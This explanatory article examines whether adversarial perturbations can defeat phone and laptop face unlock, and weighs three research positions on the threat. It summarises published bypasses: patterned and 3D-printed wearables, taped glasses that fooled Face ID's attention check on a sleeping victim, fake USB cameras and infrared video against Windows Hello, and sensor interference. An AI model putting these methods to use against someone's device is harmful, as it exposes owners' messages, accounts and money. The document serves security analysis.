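# Can adversarial perturbations fool the face recognition that unlocks devices?

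## How a phone decides whether a face is its owner's

Face unlock opens a phone or laptop by recognising its owner's face. The device stores a record of that face, compares it with the camera's image, and unlocks if the two are similar enough. Apple calls its system Face ID, Microsoft calls its laptop equivalent Windows Hello, and makers of Android phones build their own. Most face recognition now runs on neural networks, and researchers have known since 2013 that a small, carefully calculated change to an image, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a neural network give a wrong answer. Whether one could unlock somebody else's phone depends on how the phone checks a face before it unlocks.

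Face unlock supplements a passcode. The Android Open Source Project's *Biometrics*, a guide for phone makers, puts the PIN, pattern or password in a primary tier and ranks faces and fingerprints second, as more convenient but potentially less secure. iPhone owners must likewise set a passcode before they can use Face ID, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*. A phone can therefore reject a doubtful face without locking out its owner, who can still enter the passcode.

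### One unlock from start to finish

The owner first enrols their face, usually on the day they set up the device. They look into the camera, and the device computes and stores a set of numbers, called the template, that describes the face. Apple's *Biometric security* explains that the template on an iPhone covers a variety of poses, and Apple's *Facial matching security* adds that the phone discards the images as soon as it has calculated the numbers. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*, which describes Windows 10, tells people who sometimes wear certain types of glasses to enrol more than once.

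The phone stores the template in a part of its hardware that ordinary apps cannot reach. Apple's version is the Secure Enclave, and Android's is usually called a trusted execution environment. In its guidance, the Android Open Source Project also tells phone makers to sign each template with a device-specific key, so that a template copied from another phone will not work.

Raising the phone or tapping its screen wakes the camera, and software searches the picture for a face. Face ID also checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device, though owners can switch this off for accessibility. Windows Hello finds landmark points such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and continues only if the head faces the laptop to within 15 degrees either way. A recognition system then typically aligns the face by shifting and rotating the image until the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. *A Survey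 on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists alignment, noise removal and normalisation among the pre-processing tasks between the camera and the recognition model. Without this preparation, the numbers the model computes would depend on how the owner held the phone as much as on the face.

Face hardware varies considerably between devices, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Face authentication HIDL*, a technical guide for Android 10, and the hardware determines what the camera records. An ordinary camera takes a colour picture in visible light and works badly when the light is poor or comes from one side. An infrared camera records near-infrared light, so a face looks much the same in a dim room as beside a desk lamp. Microsoft adds that faces in printed photos and on LCD screens do not show up in near-infrared images.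 A depth sensor captures the shape of a face by measuring how far away each part is. Face ID combines an infrared image with a depth map, which it makes by projecting thousands of infrared dots.

The face model, a neural network, then turns the prepared image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable settings. Training adjusts those settings on example images until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Apple used over a billion images, including infrared and depth images, to develop its matching networks. The Windows 10 page describes a simpler method that uses a histogram of the light and dark differences around the landmark points, built from thousands of samples. With either method, the device compares the new numbers with the template and checks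 whether the match clears a threshold.

A good photograph of the owner also looks like the owner, so a phone needs more than a close match. An anti-spoofing check, or liveness check, tests whether a real face is in front of the camera. Face ID uses a separate neural network for this, trained to spot photos and masks. Other systems are weaker, and Android's guide includes a sample warning that device makers can show to owners who choose a weaker biometric over a stronger one: "A photo of you may unlock your device".

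A face that passes both tests unlocks the phone. Otherwise the owner can try again, but after a limited number of failures the phone requires the passcode. If a face comes fairly close to matching but fails, and the person enters the passcode immediately afterwards, Face ID takes another capture. It adds the new numbers to its enrolled data and uses them for a finite number of matches. Apple says this helps Face ID adapt to changes such as beards and make-up.

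### What counts as close enough

Researchers commonly score the closeness of two embeddings by cosine similarity. The idea is to treat each list of numbers as an arrow and to measure how nearly the two arrows point the same way. In the notation of Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, simplified a little, the score for embeddings a and b is

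similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

To get a · b, you multiply the first numbers of the two lists together, then the second numbers and so on, and add up the results. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The system accepts the face if the score exceeds a threshold its makers chose beforehand. Cosine similarity is a reasonable picture of what a phone does, but Apple's security guides don't give the iPhone's scoring formula.

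Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the template is (2, 1, 2), an arrow of length 3, and the face model produces (2, 2, 1), also of length 3, for the owner. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and dividing by the two lengths, 3 × 3, gives a similarity of 0.89. A stranger's face produces (1, −2, 2), again of length 3. The sum is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, and the similarity is 0.44. With the threshold at 0.8, the phone unlocks for the owner but not for the stranger.

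A harder case adds a second scan of the owner, in bed with a lamp behind them, and a scan of a cousin who looks like the owner.

| In front of the camera | Embedding | Similarity to the template | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, good light | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | opens | opens |
| Cousin | (4, 3, 0) | 0.73 | stays shut | opens |
| Owner, bad light | (0, 4, 3) | 0.67 | stays shut | opens |
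| Stranger | (1, −2, 2) | 0.44 | stays shut | stays shut |

At a threshold of 0.8, the phone rejects the cousin, but it also rejects its owner in bad light, who then has to type the passcode. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 lets both of them in. Because the cousin scores higher than the badly lit owner, no threshold can admit the owner and reject the cousin. A better camera or face model might raise the owner's score above the cousin's, but moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

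The false acceptance rate is the share of other people, making no effort to deceive, whom the system accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of the owner's attempts that it rejects. Mohan, an Android security engineer, treats false acceptance as a matter of security and false rejection as a matter of usability in *Better Biometrics in Android P* (2018). Evaluators often plot the two rates against each other as a curve. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, plots such curves for many algorithms tested on American police mugshots.

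Manufacturers quote the false acceptance rate most readily. Apple puts the chance that a random person could open an iPhone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1,000,000 with a single enrolled appearance, and says the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Microsoft claims a rate of less than 1 in 100,000 for Windows 10, and says the system fails to match a single enrolled user less than 5% of the time. The Android Open Source Project lists 1 in 50,000 for every class of biometric, with a false rejection rate of 10%. Apple's page gives no false rejection rate, which makes its figure harder to judge than Microsoft's, because a phone that refused everybody would have a false acceptance rate of zero.

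A more important limit is that all these numbers describe random strangers who glance at the phone without trying to impersonate its owner. Mohan points out that neither rate accounts for an active attacker, so Android 8.1 introduced the spoof acceptance rate, the share of attempts with a fake, such as a picture of the owner's face, that a system accepts in a test. A phone could reject nearly all random strangers and still accept many fakes, so the one-in-a-million figure doesn't estimate a prepared attacker's chance of success.

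### One owner or many people

Face recognition can mean verification, which checks whether a face belongs to one given person, or identification, which determines which of many people it belongs to. Police use identification when they search a mugshot collection for a match to an image from a street camera. A phone uses verification. It checks a face against its owner's template, and the result is either yes or no.

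The chance that a system wrongly matches a stranger depends on how many templates it checks, as well as on its error rate per comparison. If that error rate is one in a million, a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of matching on a phone with one template. At the same threshold, the stranger's chance of matching at least one person in a database of a million is about 63%, if the comparisons are independent. A laptop may check a face against a few templates, since a family may share it, and Windows Hello raises its threshold when several users enrol.

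An attacker who only wants to pass as somebody in a large database can pick whoever is easiest to imitate, but an attacker trying to unlock a phone has to imitate its owner.

### Attacks that calculate the image

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, or to what the camera sees, computed to make a model give a wrong answer. In the classic form, the change is too slight for a person to notice. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, describe the problem as a search for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's output. The attacker can change the embedding only by altering the image from which the face model computes it.

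Attacks on face recognition have one of two aims. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to accept them as a particular other person. The stranger in the example, who scored 0.44 against the owner's template, would have to change what the camera sees until the score passed 0.8. In dodging, the attacker wants the system not to recognise them, so a person whose face would normally score 0.89 tries to bring the score below the threshold. Dodging is useful against surveillance cameras, but on a locked phone a failed match only leads to a request for the passcode, so an attack on face unlock has to be impersonation. Vakhshiteh and colleagues note that impersonation is also harder, because dodging succeeds with any wrong answer.

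The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its structure and internal settings, and can work out how each pixel affects the result. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's answers, so a common approach is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model that the attacker does have and hope it also works on the target. When it does, researchers say that the attack transfers.

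Attacks also differ in where they make the change. A digital attack edits the pixels after the camera takes the picture, while a physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera with printed glasses, stickers, a hat or projected light. Wang and colleagues observe that a faint change spread over a whole image is hard to print and photograph accurately, and that a real attacker can alter the face but not the background. Physical attacks therefore tend to confine a stronger pattern to a patch.

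Face recognition by computer had its first successes in the early 1990s, with a method called Eigenfaces, and for two decades it relied on fairly shallow descriptions of the face, many of them designed by hand. According to Vakhshiteh and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show, in 2013, that adding a tiny amount of noise to an image could fool the deep neural networks that were then replacing older methods of image recognition. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method that computes the noise in a single step, which made it possible to produce such images with little computation.

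Face recognition was moving to deep networks at this time. DeepFace, a nine-layer network trained on 4 million facial images, came close to human performance on a standard test in 2014, and the FaceNet and VGG-Face models appeared a year later. These systems handled changes of pose, lighting and expression far better than their predecessors. They were also the kind of model that Szegedy and colleagues had shown adversarial perturbations could fool, and researchers soon tried the attack on them. Wang and colleagues collected 40 papers on physical attacks against face recognition, the earliest from 2016.

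## What someone holding a locked phone can do

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the attacker has someone else's locked phone and wants to open it by passing as its owner. A pickpocket and a jealous partner must get past the same camera, but they differ in how well they know the owner, how long they can keep the phone and who might catch them.

### Four attackers

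A thief may recognise the make of the phone but is unlikely to know anything about its face model, and may never have seen the owner's face. If they learn the owner's name, they can probably find a picture. *Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025), a study of attacks on Windows laptops, mentions social media, covert photography and screen captures from video calls as sources. The thief can then take the phone home and, unobserved, show the camera a print, a screen or their own altered face.

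They may not have long, though. Motorola told the consumer group Which? that its phones require a code after a restart or after more than four idle hours, according to Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*. After that, even a perfect imitation of the owner's face won't unlock the phone.

An acquaintance, such as a flatmate or a colleague, knows whose phone it is and has pictures of the owner from many angles or can easily take some. Extra pictures can make an attack more likely to succeed. Hu and colleagues generated fake infrared video of volunteers' faces and played it to a Windows Hello camera. About 98% of attempts succeeded when they had nine matched pairs of ordinary and infrared pictures of each volunteer, compared with 61% when they had only one pair.

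The acquaintance may have only a few minutes, such as while the owner is in the shower, and has to put the phone back without leaving signs of the attempt, such as an unexpected passcode prompt. But they can try again another day. Because the owner keeps using the phone, it seldom sits idle long enough during the day for face unlock to switch off.

An authority that has seized a phone, such as a police force or a border agency, usually knows who the owner is and may hold official photographs. It can pay specialists, buy the same model to practise on and work privately in a laboratory. All this takes time, and face unlock may stop being available before the work is done. A phone with Motorola's rule will require its code after a night in an evidence bag. An authority's resources therefore help most if it prepares before seizing the phone, which is plausible only if it has already singled out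 the owner. If the owner is in custody, officers may also be able to hold the phone up to the owner's real face, in which case the obstacle is legal and the quality of the face model hardly matters.

Someone beside a sleeping or unconscious owner doesn't need a picture, because the real face is there, with the right shape and infrared reflection. The owner may also have used the phone minutes ago. The attacker has until the owner wakes, and often nobody else is in the room. On an iPhone, the main remaining obstacle is the attention check, which requires the owner's eyes to be open and directed at the device.

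*Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (Chen, Ma and Ma, 2019) describes how researchers at a Tencent security laboratory got past that check with ordinary glasses and tape. Face ID lets people unlock their phones in sunglasses, and the researchers found that it took no depth information from the area around the eyes once it had detected glasses. In a demonstration, they stuck tape on the lenses as a crude imitation of open eyes, put the glasses on the victim, unlocked his phone and transferred his money through a payment app.

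The tape fooled only the attention check, which looks at the eyes. The face in front of the camera was the owner's, so it matched the template as usual. A thief who put on the same glasses would still have the thief's face. The researchers worked out by experiment what the check looked for, rather than computing a pattern against a particular network or owner, and they note that the glasses need no tailoring to the victim. The demonstration is good evidence that the attention check was weak in 2019, which may worry people who sleep near someone they don't trust, but it isn't evidence that a perturbation can turn one person's embedding into another's.

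### How this differs from the attacker in the research

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) introduced eyeglass frames with a computed pattern. One of its examples is an attacker who disguises her face so that a laptop or phone accepts her as an authorised user. The paper assumes that the attacker arrives after the system has been trained and can change only what she shows it. Those assumptions fit a locked phone well, but other parts of the paper's threat model don't.

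The biggest difference is what the attacker knows. For the glasses they printed and wore, Sharif and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, who can calculate from the network's settings which colours to print. None of the four attackers above starts with that knowledge. Someone holding a locked phone can't see its face model or a similarity score, only whether the phone unlocks. Even somebody who obtained the model would have to estimate the owner's template from photographs, because the phone keeps the template in protected hardware. Hu and colleagues consider the need for the model or its training data a severe limit on the use of such patterns against commercial systems. They also doubt that the patterns would pass an anti-spoofing check, since researchers who design them often leave that check out.

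The task also differed from unlocking a phone, because Sharif and colleagues attacked networks that picked the most likely person from a fixed list. The two networks they used for the printed glasses could recognize 10 and 143 people, including the attacker. An attack succeeded if the network ranked the target above everyone else on the list, although the researchers also recalculated their results with a minimum score. A phone checks only whether a face matches the owner's closely enough, so it rejects an attacker who scores below its threshold, even if they look more like the owner than like anyone else.

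The researchers' dodging results don't apply to unlocking a stolen phone, because a thief's face already doesn't match the owner's. In those tests, three of the researchers wore glasses designed to stop the networks from recognising them, and each succeeded in at least 80% of the images.

A phone thief can also change what is in front of the camera but not the pixels themselves, so lighting, pose and distance affect what the camera records. This difficulty, which Sharif and colleagues emphasise, is a good reason not to count a purely digital attack as an attack on a phone.

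Someone holding a locked phone has more control over the scene than most attackers do, which makes the phone an easier target than a street camera in this respect. Sharif and colleagues photographed the people wearing their patterns at a fixed distance, with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. They accept that an attacker in the street could not choose the lighting or the distance from the camera. A thief at home can draw the curtains, switch on a lamp and hold the phone wherever the pattern works best. The pattern also has to suit the attacker's own face, which they can photograph as often as they like.

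Privacy gives the phone thief another advantage. Sharif and colleagues wanted attacks that people at the scene or watching the camera feed would not notice. They used glasses partly because people normally wear them, and the standard frames covered only about 6.5% of the face image. This makes sense for someone who has to walk past a guard, but a thief alone with the phone can try a mask or a pattern that covers the whole face without anyone seeing it.

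An attacker whom nobody is watching can also hold up a photo of the owner, a method that has opened many phones in consumer tests. Glasses that make a thief look like the owner only to a computer are most useful where a person would notice the photo. An attacker in private therefore has less need for an adversarial perturbation, even though it is easier to use there.

### In front of the lens, at the sensor and behind the camera

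The photo, the mask and the patterned glasses are all presentation attacks, in which the camera works normally but someone shows it something false. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false images into the system behind it. Rodriguez, in *Not an iPhone issue*, stresses that the two need different defences. A check for paper texture or screen glare doesn't help if no paper or screen was in front of the camera. Rodriguez is an executive at Daon, which sells identity checks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the distinction is sound.

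Official descriptions do not always make clear what an attacker showed the camera. Hu and colleagues attacked Windows Hello by using a modified display to show the camera the enrolled person's own face in infrared, either recorded or generated. This was a presentation attack that imitated the owner directly. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-26644*, attributes it to poor handling of "adversarial input perturbations", which could be misread as meaning that a computed pattern had unlocked a laptop. Microsoft (2025) responded with an update that requires the colour camera to see a visible face as well.

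A camera's sensor turns light into an electrical signal. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, disturbed that signal with radio equipment. They put a loop of copper wire next to an unopened Samsung phone and used its front camera to film pictures of 50 people on a laptop screen. The interference added moving vertical stripes to the recordings, which they tested on seven face models. They did not test the phone's own face unlock.

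The interference mostly stopped people from matching themselves (dodging), which doesn't help someone unlock another person's phone. Fitzsimmons and Czajka set the threshold so that 0.1% of pairs of different people would match. With the interference on, a general-purpose vision model called DINOv3 rejected every genuine match, and a commercial program called VeriLook rejected 22%. The rejection rate for VGG-Face rose only from 5.2% to 7.6%, and two of the larger models performed no worse.

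The researchers also measured how often a disturbed face passed as somebody else. On VGG-Face this happened for 14% of people at the strict threshold and for 96% at a much looser one, which lets 5% of pairs of different people match. The second number sounds alarming, but chance could explain most of it. Suppose that an undisturbed face has a 5% chance of matching each of the other 49 people, and that the comparisons are independent. The chance that it matches at least one of them is

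1 − 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.92

or 92%, without any interference. Besides, a phone will open only for its owner, and the interference did not let the researchers choose whom a face would resemble. They describe an attacker with somebody's smartphone as "highly analogous" to their experiment and suggest that such a person could search for a setting that suits the one or two faces on the device. Nobody has shown that this search would succeed, and every try on a real phone would use up an unlock attempt. As things stand, the study shows that the sensor is a possible way in, but not that anyone can open a phone through it.

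An attacker's chance of replacing the camera feed with fake images depends on whose device it is. Rodriguez discusses a tool that injected generated faces into an iPhone's camera feed, and points out that the demonstration used jailbroken phones, whose built-in protections someone had deliberately removed. He adds that other routes exist, but mainly argues that injection succeeds on devices that are already compromised. A bank that asks new customers for a live selfie is still exposed, because a fraudster uses their own phone and can modify it freely. Okunytė (2026), in *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks*, reports on software for that purpose, which passes off fake photos and videos as a live camera feed. Chen and colleagues built hardware with a similar function, and warned against face login on devices that a service has not authorised.

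A stolen phone's protections are normally intact, so the thief would have to break them, or open the case and replace the camera, before injecting anything. A thief who can take control of the phone's software while it is locked may not need to fool the face model at all.

Laptops are more exposed because many accept a plug-in camera. *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) describes how researchers at the security company CyberArk exploited this in 2021. They built a USB device that presented itself as a camera and sent the laptop infrared images of the enrolled person. The colour images they sent showed the cartoon character SpongeBob, but the laptop still unlocked because Windows Hello then used only the infrared images to recognise a face.

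Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) states that the attacker needed full possession of the laptop, infrared images of its user and custom hardware, and could not attack remotely. An update in July 2021 restricted face sign-in to trusted cameras. Tsarfati had no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack, and thought it would suit a motivated attacker with a particular target, such as a journalist, an activist or a scientist.

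An attacker who injects images controls every pixel, so in principle an adversarial perturbation too faint to survive printing would reach the face model intact. But the CyberArk team didn't need a perturbation, because they could simply send an image of the owner's face. A perturbation would be worth using only for an attacker who could inject images and knew the face model but had no suitable picture of the owner. Even then, the attacker would need some other way to work out what the template looks like.

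An attacker can also change the record that the computer compares the image with, instead of the image itself. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), from a project funded by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, shows that someone with administrator rights on a Windows computer can swap the identities attached to two stored templates, so that one user's face opens the other user's account. This is a serious problem for a company whose staff share computers, but it doesn't help a thief, who has no administrator rights on a locked laptop. A Windows option called Enhanced Sign-in Security, which needs suitable hardware, mitigates the problem, and according to Microsoft it also protects against the false camera.

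### What an open phone exposes

An attacker who gets past the lock screen can read the owner's text and WhatsApp messages, look through the photos, which may include pictures of documents, and send email in the owner's name. Speight adds that Google Wallet's history shows where the owner shops and the last four digits of their bank cards. Email is probably the most valuable of these, because many online services let people reset a forgotten password through it, so the attacker can also get into accounts unrelated to the phone.

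Someone who gets past a phone's face unlock often faces another check before reaching the owner's money. Most UK banking apps and Google Wallet detect when a phone has one of the weaker kinds of face unlock and require a fingerprint or PIN instead. Fairphone told Which? that Android also automatically blocks financial apps from using Fairphone's face unlock. But some banks send security codes by text message, which anyone holding the unlocked phone can read.

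Stronger face unlock removes some of this separation. Google's Pixel 8 and its successors use an ordinary camera but meet Android's highest security class, so their owners can also use their faces for banking and payments. A successful impersonation would therefore give an attacker more on these phones than on a cheap phone that a photo can unlock. The second check, inside an app, may also accept the same face, as it did when the Tencent researchers transferred money from an iPhone.

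Someone who fools the face recognition on a work laptop can reach the company's network as well as the laptop's files. In Windows Hello for Business, the version for companies, a recognised face releases a key stored on the computer, which the computer uses to sign the employee in to the network. Insinuator describes the link between recognising the person and signing them in as loose. The network checks only the key, so it cannot detect whether the laptop recognised the right person.

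## Three views of the danger

Researchers and manufacturers disagree about how much adversarial perturbations add to the danger when a phone is lost. Many of the researchers who build attacks consider perturbations a practical threat. A group based mostly at Google argued in 2018 that researchers were worrying about the wrong attacker. Phone makers maintain that a well-built system will reject a fake face, whether or not it includes computed perturbations. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, point out that despite the many published attacks, it is "never an easy task" to assess how dangerous each one is.

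### Perturbations as a practical threat

Sharif and colleagues set out to study attacks that pose "a realistic and practical threat" to systems already in use or easy to deploy. Yang and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the company RealAI, later tried to extend such attacks to devices with better defences. Together, their work supports this argument:

1. Face models are deep neural networks, which share a weakness: a change computed to fool one network often fools another.
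2. An attacker can wear such a change, as printed glasses or a patch on the face, and so doesn't need access to the image inside the device.
3. Anti-spoofing checks look for photos, screens and masks, and a live person wearing a small accessory doesn't closely resemble any of these.
4. An attacker can therefore pass as the owner even on a device that rejects strangers and photos.

The first premise matters because a phone thief doesn't have the phone's face model. Sharif and colleagues used their glasses to attack one family of networks and relied on earlier research for the claim that adversarial images also fool others. They conclude cautiously that networks used for other purposes "may also be at risk".

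The third premise gives the reason for using a computed pattern. Other researchers had already fooled face recognition with 3D-printed masks and with pictures from social networks. Sharif and colleagues considered those methods too conspicuous and thought that liveness checks could largely stop them. Patterned glasses leave most of a real, moving face in view, so a check for a lifeless picture might not detect the attack. This reasoning makes success plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. Yang and colleagues compared seven earlier wearable attacks and found that only one had been tested against commercial anti-spoofing checks.

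Yang and colleagues also concede that most earlier physical attacks were either easy to detect or ineffective against commercial systems. A flat pattern may fool the face model, but it looks wrong in a depth map or an infrared image. Their solution is a 3D-printed patch, worn over the eyes and nose for example, whose shape and colours are both computed. The patch is meant to move the attacker's embedding towards the owner's while looking like part of a real face in colour, depth and infrared images. They report some successes on two phones but don't name the makers, so readers can't compare the results with what is known about a particular phone.

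The patch also has features of both a perturbation and a mask. Its computation starts from an estimate of the victim's face, made from a photo, and adjusts the shape and colours within the range of plausible human faces. The finished patch is therefore partly based on the victim's real features. This may help it fool models it was not computed on, but it makes it harder to tell how much of its success comes from a weakness peculiar to neural networks and how much from its resemblance to the victim.

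If the argument is right, even a good record against photos is weak evidence that a device is safe. Sharif and colleagues conclude that engineers should build machine learning into systems only if it is robust against such attacks. In a 2024 survey of the field, Wang and colleagues still described the threats as severe.

### Perturbations as the wrong worry

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, don't dispute that small changes can fool neural networks. Their complaint is about the many papers that propose defences against small changes and present them as improvements in security. They found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image x, which the model normally classifies correctly, and may add a change δ to make the model err. The change must be smaller than a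 fixed limit:

‖δ‖ < ε

Gilmer and colleagues ask which real attacker has to obey that limit. They hold that anyone who claims to improve security should describe a plausible attacker, including what the attacker wants, knows and can submit, and give at least one real example. They then sort attackers by what each can submit.

| Constraint on the attacker | What the attacker can submit | Example |
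|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None that they found compelling |
| Same content | A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match that viewers still want to watch |
| Not suspicious | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise worn past security guards |
| Required content | Anything that contains the necessary content | Spam or malware |
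| No constraint | Anything at all | A false face shown to a stolen smartphone |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change to the input, and couldn't find a convincing one. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, but if a subtle change fails, they can usually try an obvious one. A popular example is a stop sign altered so slightly that only a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and already happens. They conclude that defences against small changes lack a strong security motivation, although the research may be worthwhile for other reasons.

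They do find some attacks on face recognition compelling. In their main example, a group of people banned from an area want to get one member inside, no matter which. Cameras search for their faces, while guards who don't know the faces watch for suspicious behaviour. The intruder can therefore wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face, however different it is from their own. If there are no guards, the intruder doesn't even need to look normal.

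Their objection to the eyeglass attack concerns a different situation, a checkpoint where the attacker has to impersonate a particular authorised person. They argue that the attacker would do best to fool both the camera and any guards, and so would prefer "a high quality prosthetic disguise" to glasses that fooled only the computer. Since face recognition makes mistakes, a guard might have instructions to compare each visitor with the picture the system has matched. That check would expose someone in patterned glasses but might not expose someone in a good disguise.

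This is a good argument about a guarded door, but not about a phone that a thief can try to unlock in private. Sharif and colleagues also mentioned phones and laptops, but Gilmer and colleagues leave these out when they discuss the glasses. They also don't consider the claim that liveness checks would catch a mask more easily than glasses.

Elsewhere in the paper, they do discuss an attacker who wants to unlock a stolen smartphone that recognises its owner from depth and intensity images, such as the iPhone X. They classify this attacker as unconstrained, except that the attack must work in the physical world. They add that successful attacks already exist, citing a news report about hackers who said they had broken Face ID.

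In this short passage, Gilmer and colleagues don't compare a photo, a mask and a computed pattern as ways to open the phone. But their classification implies that a face model that resists only small changes gives the owner little assurance, because a phone thief has no reason to keep a change small or hidden. An unconstrained attacker can also use patterned glasses if they work better than the alternatives. The argument therefore gives phone makers a good reason not to concentrate on imperceptible changes, but it doesn't show that computed patterns are harmless.

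They also warn that a defence can make matters worse. In the simplest attack they describe, the attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. On a phone, this would be a stranger looking into the camera. Many of the defences they reviewed made the model less accurate on ordinary images, and so more vulnerable to this attack. To show how easily people find errors, they collected pictures that had fooled a smartphone app for recognising hot dogs, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The users who took the pictures apparently had no special expertise.

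Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had helped develop the fast method of computing perturbations in 2014, disagreed with this part of the argument. He wrote in a separate subsection that the number of possible errors usually matters less for security than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it on several models. Face unlock illustrates his point. A thief gains little from the fact that one stranger in a million could open the phone, because the thief doesn't know who that stranger is. A pattern the thief could compute and print at home would be far more useful, even if such patterns were extremely rare among all possible images.

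### A well-built system as a sufficient defence

Manufacturers judge the whole device, and the face model is only one part of it. Apple argues that a print or a digital photo lacks the depth information Face ID uses, and relies on its anti-spoofing network to reject masks. An attacker who produces a matching embedding still fails if the phone recognises the object as a fake. The phone also requires the passcode after five failed attempts, according to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*. On this view, an attacker must beat all the checks at the same time and within a few attempts.

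Some invented numbers show how much the limit on attempts can add. Suppose that a fake face matches the owner's template in half of all attempts and passes the anti-spoofing check in a tenth of them. If the two results are independent, the fake passes both in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23%. With a hundred attempts, the chance would be over 99%.

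The two results may not be independent, as the calculation requires. Yang and colleagues designed their patch so that one object would satisfy both checks. In the example, if a fake matched the template every time it passed the anti-spoofing check, it would succeed in 10% of attempts, and its chance of success over five attempts would rise to 41%. An attacker can also practise on another phone of the same model without using up attempts on the stolen one. The practice phone won't contain the owner's template, however, so it is more useful for testing a fake against the anti-spoofing check than for testing its resemblance to the owner.

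Researchers who build attacks accept that limits on attempts matter. Sharif and colleagues say that a low success rate may be enough against a system that allows unlimited attempts but not against one that restricts them. They also attacked a commercial online service and concluded that restricting queries won't always stop an attacker. But that attack used digital images, relied on the confidence scores the service returned, and needed far more queries than the five attempts an iPhone allows.

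The iPhone also limits how long a thief has to fool Face ID. It requires the passcode after a restart, or if nobody has unlocked it for more than 48 hours. If nobody has entered the passcode for six and a half days, that limit drops to four hours since the last Face ID unlock. The owner can also disable Face ID remotely by marking the phone as lost. A thief who needs a week after the theft to make a fake will therefore be too late to use it.

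Google makes a similar claim for its recent Pixel phones, which rely on an ordinary camera. In its 2023 announcement, *Meet Pixel 8 and Pixel 8 Pro, our newest phones*, Google credited the Pixel 8's security class to advances in machine learning. According to Android Authority, the Pixel 7 was in the lowest class, and phones in the highest class have a very low chance of accepting a photo or a lookalike. The rating isn't independent, since Google both makes the Pixel and leads the development of Android.

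The Pixel's camera still needs light. In *Google could soon solve Pixel's biggest face unlock flaw*, Siddiqui (2026) calls face unlock on recent Pixels "practically useless" in the dark. Google advertises the Pixel 11 as more secure and more accurate in low light than the Pixel 10, according to 9to5Google's *Face Unlock on Pixel 11 series works better in low light*. Siddiqui found code for another feature that would probably brighten the screen to light the owner's face. This would help the owner unlock the phone in the dark, but the phone would still lack a depth sensor.

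A phone's brand is a poor guide to which defences it has. Davies (2026) reports in *Apple just gave iPhone Duo face unlock* that Apple has added a camera-based face unlock with limited capabilities to the iPhone Duo. Apple's case for Face ID depends on depth sensing, so it doesn't automatically apply to the Duo's face unlock.

The manufacturers' argument is plausible, but much of its support comes from their own descriptions of their designs. Apple's guides to Face ID give the odds that a random stranger could unlock a device but no spoof acceptance rate, so readers can't use them to estimate how often a carefully made fake would succeed.

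### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about whether a computed pattern still works once someone has printed it and worn it in front of a camera. Sharif and colleagues believe it does, but accept that they tested a narrower range of conditions than an attacker might meet. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who propose their own attack using infrared glasses, write that earlier patterns often look suspicious, are sensitive to environmental noise or have limited success in practice. Of these problems, only sensitivity to noise and limited success would hinder a thief alone with a phone.

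The pattern also has to work on a model the attacker has never seen. Whether it does depends on how much that model has in common with the surrogate. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reports that RealAI's glasses opened all 19 Android phones in a test but not an iPhone 11. This result gives both sides some support, because it suggests that patterns can transfer to commercial phones and that a better-defended phone can resist them. The test doesn't show whether the iPhone's face model or another check stopped the glasses.

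Apple and the Tsinghua group both consider depth and infrared sensing an obstacle to flat patterns, but they disagree about whether a shaped object can overcome it. If a single patch can fool both the face model and the anti-spoofing check, adding more checks will help less than one would expect from their number.

Gilmer and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether an attacker needs a perturbation. Sharif and colleagues have a stronger case for glasses on a phone that rejects photos, but they still have to show that glasses with a computed pattern work better than a good mask. A thief will care about each method's cost and reliability, not which weakness it exploits.

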